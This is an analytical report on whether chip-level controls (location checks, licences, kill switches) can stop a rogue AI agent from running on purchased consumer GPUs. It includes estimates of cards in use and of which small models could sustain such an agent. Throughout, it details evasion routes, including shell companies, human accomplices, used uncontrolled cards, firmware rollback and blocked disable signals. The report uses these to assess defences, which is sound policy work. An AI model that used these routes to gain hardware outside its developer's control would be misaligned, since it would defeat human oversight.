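# Consumer GPUs already in use and the limits of controls built into new AI chips

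## Chip-level controls, rogue AI agents and graphics cards already sold

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Chip designers built GPUs to draw images in video games, and the same arithmetic later proved useful for training and running AI models. Because AI systems need such hardware, and only a handful of companies design and make the best of it, researchers and legislators have proposed governing AI partly through its chips. Some proposals would build controls into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device, so that someone other than the holder could check where the chip is or stop it from working. The main chip-level controls, which the research literature calls hardware-enabled mechanisms, are location verification, operating licences and remote disable.

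Most of this work concerns chips that have not been made yet or have only recently gone on sale. Many millions of graphics cards in home PCs and office workstations have no usable controls of this kind, and their owners can sell them to almost anyone. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the pool of chips without controls will keep growing until the controls arrive. They mainly discuss AI chips in data centres. Gaming and workstation cards pose a similar problem, except that the buyer is an AI agent that has escaped its developer and needs somewhere to run.

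### The purchased-hardware route

A rogue agent is an AI system that acts outside its developer's control and works to keep itself running. It consists of a file of weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software that runs them. It needs a computer with enough memory and speed. The agent could break into other people's computers, rent capacity from a cloud company, or get machines of its own.

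A rogue AI agent that rents chips has to go through a company, which can refuse to serve it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and counts refusal of service by cloud companies among those that already work. A provider can suspend an account or restrict the chips a customer may use. The customer can get around these limits by splitting the work among several providers or moving to one in a laxer country. The limits don't apply to machines on the customer's own premises.

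The remaining way for a rogue agent to get computing power is to buy machines, new or used, instead of renting them. Because it can't handle hardware itself, it would need at least one person to take delivery of the cards, plug them in and deal with the electricity company. That person might be an accomplice, or might believe the client is a small business, which would be easy to set up. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that anyone willing to break the law can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Exposing one can take investigators years.

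GPUs are sold in separate product lines. Consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX series, are for gaming and general PC use. Workstation GPUs are for professional desktops used in engineering or film work, and usually have more memory. Both come on a board, or "card", that fits an ordinary computer. Data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are for servers and have the fast direct links to one another that large training runs depend on. The H100 also has security hardware that cloud companies want: cryptographic keys fused into the chip at manufacture, and a start-up check that the firmware is genuine.

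The boundary between consumer GPUs and AI chips is partly commercial. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming GPUs in large numbers and connected them for AI training, violating Nvidia's terms of service, because the cards were cheaper or were not subject to export controls. A rogue agent would have the same reasons to do this and would be less concerned about violating the terms.

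Chip-level controls are one proposed way to deal with buyers who run AI on their own chips, since no cloud company can refuse them service. Few sources connect these controls to rogue AI agents, but the blog analysis *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without permission, among the uses that monitored chips might reveal. It also suggests that such incidents could push allied governments to adopt controls in a hurry.

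### Location verification

Location verification shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a known place. A regulator or manufacturer sets up "landmark" servers at known addresses. A server sends the chip a fresh message over the internet, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has, and the answer goes back. The signature proves which chip replied. The delay puts a ceiling on how far away it can be, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the rule as

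D = 200 × T

where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D the greatest possible distance in kilometres. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means 5 each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Replies to several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

A stricter regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no cabling can exceed. The same reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km. Based on experiments with real network delays, IAPS expects that with these wider circles, owners who report their chips' locations honestly would often be unable to prove them, perhaps more than half the time.

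A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because whoever runs the machine can add delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. Ordinary internet routing also adds a lot of delay. In the IAPS data, a message between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. The study proposes setting a time limit and treating any slower chip as one that might be in a forbidden place. Private fibre lines can make a chip look closer than it is if the regulator has calibrated distance against the delays of the public internet.

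This is the most mature of the controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report a rudimentary prototype on H100s and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. They estimate that firmware would cost under $1 million and servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Bill Foster, a US congressman, recalls Nvidia representatives agreeing privately that they could meet the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia's trade association had called those requirements "potentially infeasible".

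Against a rogue agent, the location check has a more basic weakness than spoofing, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. The agent doesn't need to be in a forbidden country, and cards in a rented unit in Ohio would pass the check.

### Operating licences

An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that lets a chip do a set amount of work and then runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a simple version:

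1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file containing that ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. It signs the file with its private key.
2. At start-up the chip checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
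3. If everything fits, the chip records the licence as used and credits the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under six days of continuous use on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. Other designs slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one from the research organisation RAND that cuts performance to 1% when the licence expires.

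A licence is a file, so someone can carry it on a memory stick to a machine that has no internet connection. A holder can also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests asking for proof that the chip has used its old ones before granting more.

Licensing can screen users in a way that a location check cannot, because a regulator decides whether to grant each licence. This might not stop a rogue AI agent, since an application from a registered company with a plausible business looks much the same whether a person or an AI system is behind it. The regulator would need other evidence to tell them apart.

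### Remote disable

A remote disable, or kill switch, stops a chip from a distance. In the simplest version, an official sends an "off" signal and the chip shuts down, which works only if the signal arrives. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that there is no reliable way to send this signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet. An agent that controlled its own machines could also block the signal.

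Petrie's design works as a dead man's switch, so the chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout the chip, and each controls an essential operation. When the power comes on, every block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. The owner passes this number to the authoriser, who returns a licence valid only for that number, so old licences can't be reused. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of a chip like the H100.

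In this form, remote disable amounts to an operating licence built into the chip. It could be combined with location checks: IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if it cannot verify where it is. Remote disable is politically harder than location checks alone. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and has argued against adding them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check does not require one. Ansari places software-based location checks in the near term, says that off-switches and remote disable still need research and development, and expects many governments to reject a switch under foreign control.

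### What the controls need, and what they are for

| Control | What the chip must have | When it needs a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A private key the holder cannot read; firmware that answers the server | At every check |
| Operating licence | A fixed device ID; firmware the holder cannot replace; a protected record of used licences | Never, if someone delivers the licence by hand |
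| Remote disable by order | Firmware that recognises and obeys a genuine order | When the order goes out |
| Remote disable by expiry | The same features as a licence, or security blocks in the silicon | Only to renew, and then possibly by hand |

The private key must stay secret because a holder who could read it could, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, copy it to a second chip in a permitted place and have that chip answer the server. The firmware contains the rules, so a holder who can install different firmware, or go back to a version from before the licence scheme, can remove the control. The usual defences are a manufacturer's signature, which the chip checks at start-up, and a counter that only moves forward and blocks older versions. Even with these defences, Petrie warns, one flawed official release could leave every chip that has not updated past it with a permanent way around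 the control.

Location verification also requires the chip to be enrolled in the scheme. IAPS stresses that it lets owners make checkable claims about their own chips and does not let regulators monitor chips against the owner's will. A missing reply is suspicious only if a registry lists the chip as one that should respond, and nobody would expect a reply from a card bought second-hand for cash.

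These requirements make more sense given that their designers mostly wanted to stop smuggling. Reuters described Foster's original plan as a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers location checks as a way for countries to confirm that others are keeping their word. CNAS adds the aim of preventing large-scale training by untrusted users, and even defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as features of data-centre hardware. The narrow focus has a good reason. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them leave nearly everyone else unaffected, while developers of frontier models may use more than 100,000 H100s at a time.

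A rogue agent differs from the adversaries these controls were designed to stop. It already has its weights, so it needs only enough hardware to run its model. It may also be small, whereas Petrie designed the security blocks against unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main adversary. The earlier firmware design likewise relies on physical attacks being hard to repeat across thousands of chips, so it offers little protection against physical attacks by someone who needs only a few dozen. Ansari cites work by Puri finding that models well below the usual computing thresholds can be dangerous, but that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a great deal of ordinary academic and business use.

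### What would count as closing the route

Controls prevent a rogue AI agent from running on purchased hardware only if an agent with money cannot obtain enough uncontrolled cards to run copies of a capable model. A capable model is one that can keep the operation going by earning or stealing money, managing its machines and dealing with the people it depends on. An uncontrolled card is one with no working control, either because nobody built one in or because somebody has disabled it. This test assumes the agent has money because its finances are a separate question, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined in its analysis of rogue replication. The test covers cards from any seller, so a ban on new uncontrolled cards does not meet it if the agent can buy old ones.

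A measure that fails this test can still limit how many cards an agent gets. An agent that can find 50 cards but not 50,000 can keep a few copies of itself running, but it can do less fraud, hacking or research than one with a data centre. A measure can also delay the agent by making cards scarcer or forcing it to buy small lots from many sellers. How useful a delay is depends on whether anyone is looking for the agent in the meantime.

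People who work on export controls usually settle for these lesser effects. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism need not be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for smuggling, because a state that gets fewer chips can do less. It also works for limiting a rogue agent's growth, but much less well for preventing its survival, because a single working copy on a few old cards might be enough for the agent to survive.

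## Counting the graphics cards in use

The number of graphics cards already in use limits how many a rogue agent could buy second-hand. People who doubt that controls on new chips would work often say hundreds of millions of GPUs are already in private hands. Whether that is true depends on which GPUs they mean. Sales figures are public, but there is no free count of the cards in use, so an estimate has to start from sales and work out how many of those cards are still running.

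### Boards, laptops and processor graphics

PCs use three kinds of GPU. Most processors include a small one (integrated graphics) that uses some of the computer's main memory. Many gaming laptops also have a separate, or discrete, GPU soldered to the main circuit board. Desktop PCs can hold an add-in board, the trade's name for a graphics card that plugs into a slot. Only the add-in board is easy to remove, sell on its own and combine with others in one machine.

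Jon Peddie Research (JPR), a market analyst firm, publishes sales figures for all of these. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that 72.8 million PC GPUs of every kind shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would total more than 290 million, so a count that includes integrated graphics reaches hundreds of millions within a year. In an older forecast, which TechPowerUp (2021) reprinted, JPR expected the world's stock of PC GPUs to reach 3.3 billion by 2025.

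JPR counted 11.2 million add-in boards in the same quarter, about 15% of the total. It counts data-centre accelerators separately and estimates that 3.75 million shipped, or one for every three add-in boards.

The 2021 forecast also expected 26% of PCs to have a discrete GPU. That percentage can't be applied to the 3.3 billion total, because 3.3 billion is a count of GPUs and many PCs have two. Multiplying the two figures would give about 870 million discrete GPUs, which would also equal 19 years of add-in board sales at the 2025 rate.

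### From boards sold to boards in use

Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, puts shipments at 44.8 million boards in 2025 and forecasts 33.6 million for 2028, 25% fewer. He attributes the latest quarterly drop mainly to higher memory prices, driven by demand from AI companies. Gamers had also bought early to avoid the price rises, and no new products gave them a reason to replace their cards.

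JPR also estimates the installed base (all boards in use), but it sells the full model in a $3,000 report. Its free releases have usually given only a forecast for a few years ahead, and that forecast has changed a great deal.

| Quarter the release covers | Boards shipped in that quarter | Forecast of boards in use |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 million | 119 million in 2028 |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 million | 163 million in 2028 |
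| Q3 2025 | 12.0 million | 152 million in 2029 |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 million | 172 million in 2028 or 2029 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 million | 193 million in 2030 |

Two of these forecasts are for 2028. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 119 million boards, and GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’25 AIB market report* (2025), published nine months later, gives 163 million. Quarterly shipments rose by 3.5 million in the meantime, which could explain most of the difference if JPR expected the increase to last for several years. The long-range forecasts may therefore depend heavily on shipments in the last few quarters.

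The later increase is harder to explain. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, forecast 152 million boards in use in 2029, while Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecast 193 million for 2030. One more year adds only the boards sold minus the boards that go out of use, so to gain 41 million, people would have to buy nearly as many boards as they did in 2025 and retire almost none. JPR had also lowered its sales forecast, from a decline of 0.7% a year to a decline of 2.5%. It probably changed some other assumption, perhaps how long people keep their cards.

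The releases are also inconsistent. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q4'25 AIB report* gives 2028 as the final year of the 172 million forecast, while I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026) gives 2029. In November 2026, JPR reported a quarterly fall in add-in boards of 4% in one release and 9.9% in another a week later. The forecasts can place the stock between about 120 and 190 million boards but can't narrow it much further. They describe the end of the decade, so using them for 2026 assumes that the stock is changing slowly.

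There is a simple way to check a figure in that range. When sales are steady,

stock = yearly sales × average years in use

so a stock of 150 million boards and sales of 45 million a year imply that a board stays in use for about 3.3 years. That looks short. Valve, the company behind the PC game shop Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month, and its results show many older cards. In the September 2026 table from Steam (2026), desktop models listed by name account for about 66% of machines. Nearly half of those cards belong to generations older than Nvidia's RTX 40 series, which came out in October 2022. Shops went on selling some of the older models for years, including the RTX 3060, so the cards themselves may be newer than their designs. Even so, the list suggests an average life of more than 3.3 years.

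Sales were lower before 2025, which explains part of the gap. Judging by JPR's growth rates, about 9.5 million boards were sold in the second quarter of 2024. Another 8.1 million were sold in the third quarter, for a pace of roughly 35 million a year. At that rate, 150 million boards is 4.3 years of sales, which fits an average life of about four years reasonably well. If people keep their cards for five years and sales average 45 million a year, the stock is 225 million.

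### Discrete GPUs in laptops

JPR's free releases don't include the number of laptops with a discrete GPU, and the published totals allow only a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, 72.8 million GPUs and about 61.4 million processors shipped. Some processors have no integrated graphics, and each of these means one more discrete GPU in the total. If every processor had integrated graphics, only 11.4 million GPUs would be discrete, barely more than the 11.2 million add-in boards, which would leave almost none for laptops. If one processor in ten had none, about 17.5 million GPUs would be discrete, with roughly 6 million of them in laptops. Over four years, that rate would add up to about 100 million laptop GPUs.

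The Steam survey suggests a lower number of laptop GPUs. In September 2026, about 13% of machines in the survey had a GPU whose name marked it as a laptop model, which is one for every five desktop cards. With 150 million add-in boards in use, that ratio gives 30 million laptop GPUs. This is probably too low, because many older laptop GPUs have the same names as desktop cards, and the survey doesn't cover laptops that people use only for work.

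The total for boards and laptops is therefore about 180 to 250 million, so the claim of hundreds of millions is roughly right for discrete GPUs of all kinds. Laptops are less useful to a rogue agent than boards, because a buyer also has to pay for the screen and keyboard and can't move the GPU into a machine with several others. Few laptop GPUs have much memory. The laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 24 GB, but it is too rare to appear by name in Steam's September list. The estimates at the end of this section leave laptops out.

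### How much memory the cards have

A card's memory limits which AI models it can run, so cards with 24 GB or more should be counted separately. JPR doesn't publish that count, so this estimate uses the Steam survey. According to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), 25.9% of machines had 16 GB of GPU memory in July 2026 and 5.43% had 24 GB. If 5.43% of 150 million boards had 24 GB, that would be about 8 million cards.

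Only 6.8% of machines in the survey had 16 GB a year earlier, in August 2025, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). Most of the growth probably came from a change in how Steam counts memory, although PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) took it as a sign that gamers were buying high-end cards.

Between the December table from Steam (2025) and the January table from Steam (2026), the share of machines listed with 24 GB of video memory rose from 2.29% to 3.85%, and the share with 16 GB rose from 8.70% to 14.55%. Over the same month, cards known to have 24 GB or more became slightly less common, and the share of machines listed with only 512 MB fell from 7.77% to 4.27%. Integrated graphics often report such a small figure, so Steam may have begun to count the system memory that some of these machines can borrow as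 video memory.

Valve has admitted that Steam misreported the memory on some graphics cards, according to February patch notes quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). The full notes, in SteamDeckHQ's *Steam Deck beta client fixes hardware survey VRAM* (2026), add that when a computer has more than one GPU, Steam now reports the one with the most memory. This rule could create a new distortion. If a desktop has a 12 GB card and integrated graphics that can borrow 16 GB of system memory, Steam could record it as a 16 GB machine.

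The September 2026 results fit this explanation. Listed models that normally have 12 GB add up to nearly 16% of machines, but Steam recorded only 13.06% with that amount. It recorded 27.21% with 16 GB, more than the listed models can account for. Several cards, including the RTX 5060 Ti, come in 8 GB and 16 GB versions that the survey doesn't separate, but even if all of them had 16 GB, the listed 16 GB models would reach only 15.4% of machines. Steam also found 22 GB in 1.04% of machines, although no common gaming card is sold with that much. HotHardware likewise suspected that the July figures included integrated graphics, especially in handheld gaming PCs.

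Adding up the individual models gives a better count of cards with at least 24 GB. Four are common enough for Steam to list: Nvidia's RTX 3090 (24 GB), RTX 4090 (24 GB) and RTX 5090 (32 GB), and AMD's RX 7900 XTX (24 GB). In the November table from Steam (2025), before the jump, their combined share was close to the recorded memory figures. By September 2026, the two differed widely.

| Month | Machines recorded with 24 GB | Machines recorded with 32 GB | The four listed cards together |
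|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.20% | 0.59% | 2.11% |
| December 2025 | 2.29% | 0.62% | 2.10% |
| January 2026 | 3.85% | 0.87% | 2.02% |
| September 2026 | 5.50% | 1.41% | 1.77% |

In November 2025 the four cards could account for all but 0.7 percentage points of the recorded memory shares. Rarer models, such as workstation cards, could make up that difference, but they could hardly explain a 5-point gap less than a year later.

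In the newest results, for November 2026, the share of machines with 24 GB has swung back almost to its late-2025 level and is now much closer to what the card names suggest. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports 35.01% of machines with 8 GB, 20.81% with 12 GB, 17.07% with 16 GB and 2.32% with 24 GB. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks such extreme swings look more like a sampling error or a change in detection than a real shift in hardware.

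The sample is also limited to users whom Steam invited and who agreed to take part, as Lilly (2026) explains in *Radeon RX 9070 XT Dethrones Older GPUs As Steam's Top AMD Card*. Changes in who is sampled can move the results sharply. In February 2026, TweakTown (2026) reported that Nvidia's share of GPUs had risen by about 10 points in a month to 84.7%, with more data from internet cafés among the likely reasons. Something similar may have happened in September, when the share of machines set to Simplified Chinese rose by more than 7 points and the RTX 5070 gained 2.3 points. By November the RTX 5070 had fallen from 5.86% of machines to 3.68%.

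The survey omits machines without Steam, which probably matters most for the cards of interest here. Engineers' workstations and PCs built to run AI are more likely than a typical gaming PC to have a card with 24 GB or more. But many office desktops with add-in graphics cards have cheap ones that only drive extra monitors. Omitting these two groups skews the estimate in opposite directions, and the survey can't show which effect is larger.

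### Low, middle and high estimates

Steam's percentages are shares of all machines, and about a third of those have no desktop card that the survey lists by name. Dividing a percentage by the share of machines that do have one gives a share of desktop cards (add-in boards). That divisor was about 64% in November 2025, so the four listed cards, at 2.11% of machines, made up about 3.3% of desktop cards.

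| Estimate | Add-in boards in use | Share with 24 GB or more | Boards with 24 GB or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 million | 1.8% | 2 million |
| Middle | 150 million | 3.3% | 5 million |
| High | 225 million | 4.4% | 10 million |

The low estimate uses JPR's smallest forecast for the stock. For memory, it uses the four cards' share of all machines in September 2026 without adjusting it upwards, assuming that boards outside the survey are mostly weaker. The high estimate assumes that people keep cards for five years and counts all the 24 GB and 32 GB machines that Steam recorded in November 2025, which allows for models too rare to be on the list.

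The middle estimate of 5 million cards with 24 GB or more is well below the 8 million that the July survey implies. The November 2026 results support the lower number. If about two-thirds of machines still have a desktop card, a 24 GB share of 2.32% gives about 5.3 million cards. A figure of 8 million is still possible, but only if the stock is larger than assumed or many high-memory cards are in machines that the Steam survey doesn't cover.

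Cards with 16 GB are more common but harder to count, because some models come in two memory sizes. The listed cards that always have 16 GB made up about 12% of desktop cards in September 2026. Including every card that might have 16 GB raises the share to 23%. In a stock of 150 million cards, that would be between 18 and 35 million cards with 16 GB.

By these estimates, the claim of hundreds of millions is too high for add-in boards unless people keep them for about five years on average. For cards with 24 GB or more, it is too high by a factor of at least 20. That still leaves a few million of these cards, or 2 million by the low estimate, for a buyer who needs only dozens.

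These figures leave out working cards that nobody is using. JPR's installed base covers boards in use, and the Steam survey covers computers that someone has switched on. Neither includes cards in drawers, stored PCs or dealers' stocks of used parts. In a steady market, about as many cards go out of use each year as people buy, which here means around 40 million. If one in ten of those still worked and stayed in storage, the number in storage would grow by 4 million a year. Most would be older models with little memory, since cards with 24 GB were rare before the RTX 3090 came out in 2020.

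## Which of these cards can run a capable AI agent

Some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) fit on a single gaming card, while the largest need dozens. So the estimate of about 5 million cards with 24 GB or more of memory matters only if a model that fits in 24 GB is good enough to keep an operation going.

### How much memory a model needs

To write each token (a word or part of a word), a GPU has to read the model's weights, so they should be in memory that it can reach quickly. The amount needed is

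memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often release models with two bytes per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB instead of 54 GB.

Most of the working memory is a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, and this cache grows with the length of the text. An agent's text gets long because it includes instructions, the files the agent reads, the output of its commands and its own reasoning.

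The research group Epoch AI used a more detailed version of this rule in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). The group allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, about 7% more than a gigabyte) of cache for an 8,000-token text, and 2 GiB for other software. By this estimate, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 22.2 GiB and only just fits on a 24 GB card. On a 32 GB card, the limit is about 40 billion parameters.

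*Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes Microsoft's software for running Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, on a PC. The 4-bit version takes up about 18 GB, not the 13.5 GB expected at 4 bits per parameter, probably because some parts of the model keep more bits. A 24 GB card can handle up to 64,000 tokens of text, and a 32 GB card can handle the model's full 262,000. Epoch AI had set aside more than 6 GB for just 8,000 tokens. Newer models seem to need much less cache per token, and Microsoft also quantises the cache.

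By the simple rule, a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a 16 GB card with 2.5 GB to spare, but Microsoft's version does not. The owner of such a card would need a smaller version of the model and would have to keep texts short. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* presents a much more compressed version of the same Qwen model, which takes up 5.9 GB, or about 1.75 bits per parameter, and would fit on an 8 GB card. PrismML calls it by far the strongest model for agent work among models that take up a similar amount of memory, but that comparison doesn't show how much ability the model lost in compression. If the loss is small, tens of millions of cards are usable.

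The largest open models are far too big for any single card. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 GB, so the weights alone would need 59 cards with 24 GB of memory each.

### Splitting a model over many cards

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The owner can put a few consecutive layers on each card. Little data then passes between cards, so an ordinary network is fast enough. But when the model is processing a single text, only one card is busy at a time. Processing many texts together keeps all the cards busy, though it doesn't make any single text faster, and each text needs its own cache.

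The owner can instead divide each layer among all the cards so that they work at the same time. The cards then have to combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, so a model with 60 layers would need 120 exchanges for every token. If each exchange between ordinary PCs took a fifth of a millisecond, the exchanges would take 24 milliseconds per token. That would limit the model to about 40 tokens a second even if the calculations took no time. Data-centre accelerators have direct links to cut this delay. An H100's links carry up to 900 GB a second, while the slot that an RTX 4090 plugs into carries about 32 GB a second each way. Even with eight cards in each machine, Kimi K3 would need eight machines.

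Many of the largest open models use a design called mixture of experts to reduce the work per token. Much of the network is divided into separate blocks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token, but all of them have to be in memory because the model may use different ones for the next token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token, according to *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 276 GB of storage but reads only about 8 GB for each token.

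The amount read matters because it sets a rough limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token

An RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 GB a second, which limits a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for each token) with 27 billion parameters to about 75 tokens a second. DeepSeek's model could reach about 125 if all its weights were in equally fast memory. Software such as Microsoft's can exceed these limits by using a small "drafter" model to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together.

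Mixture of experts also makes main memory more useful. The owner can keep the parts of the model that every token uses on the graphics card and put the experts in main memory, which is cheaper per gigabyte but slower. A typical desktop reads main memory at about 90 GB a second. If all 8 GB needed for each token came from there, DeepSeek's model would generate about 11 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for an agent that works around the clock. Few desktops can hold 276 GB of main memory, so the owner would probably need a server or workstation board.

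This works less well for the biggest models. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion per token, according to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). It would have to read 47.5 GB per token, so it would generate fewer than two tokens a second from desktop memory. A 110,000-token task would take about 16 hours.

### Desktops with shared memory

In some desktop computers, the processor and GPU share one large pool of memory, so the GPU can use most of it. The main examples went on sale in 2025.

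| Machine or card | Largest memory | Approximate memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 820 GB a second |
| PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB a second |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB a second |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, for comparison | 24 GB | 1,000 GB a second |

A 512 GB Mac Studio can hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4 bits with room for a long text. The Mac's memory is fast enough for about 100 tokens a second in theory, though real speeds would be lower. Holding the model's weights alone would take 12 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Three of these Macs could hold Kimi K3's weights, with little left for working memory. The Macs have less computing power than a top gaming card, so they take longer to process a long document before producing a response.

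The count of add-in boards does not include these machines, because their GPU is part of the main processor or shares a package with it. They are probably few compared with gaming cards, and the versions with the most memory are expensive. A buyer who wants to run a fairly large model would still find one of them more convenient than a dozen cards, because it needs no special assembly.

### How far one-card models trailed the frontier in 2025

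In a 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how long models that fit on one gaming card take to match the best models of any kind. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best gaming card and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. It then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the strongest open models below those limits, and another to the scores of the best models overall. The lag is the average distance between the two lines in months.

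| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but warned that it may be somewhat longer in real use because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions with correct answers. This fits the warning, although LM Arena's voters may also prefer an answer for its style. LM Arena was also the benchmark on which small models were catching up, with their scores rising by about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

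The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index included GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time. The study excluded models that need system memory or extreme quantisation, and Epoch AI expected that including them would shorten the lag modestly.

The larger problem in assessing a rogue agent is that these measures mostly test question answering. An agent also has to issue commands, notice when one has failed and keep going for hours. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the best models scored too high for the test to separate them.

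### One-card models on agent tasks in late 2026

Small models have become much better at agent work since the Epoch study. 凤凰网's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026) compares Qwen3.8-27B with its same-size predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. The newer model scored 33.4 on JobBench, a test of professional tasks, up from 21.8, and 73.0 on a test of command-line work, up from 63.4. 智东西 reports that it also beat Claude Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about six months earlier, so on those tests the lag was at the short end of Epoch AI's range.

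Most of those scores come from Alibaba's own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B is level with the much larger Kimi K2.7 Code. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) reports 72.7% for Kimi K2.7 Code and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026.

Newer tests show a much larger gap between one-card models and the leading model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The two strongest one-card models in the early November results, Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, both scored 20. Nanbeige4.3-33B comes from the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform. Both models use all their parameters for every token. Their scores on individual agent tests differed widely.

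| Test | Work involved | Best model tested for the v5 launch | Qwen3.8-27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at the command line | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 6% | 30% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 15% | 11% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in online business software | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 48% | 53% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work on long projects | 1812 points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1391 points | 1162 points |

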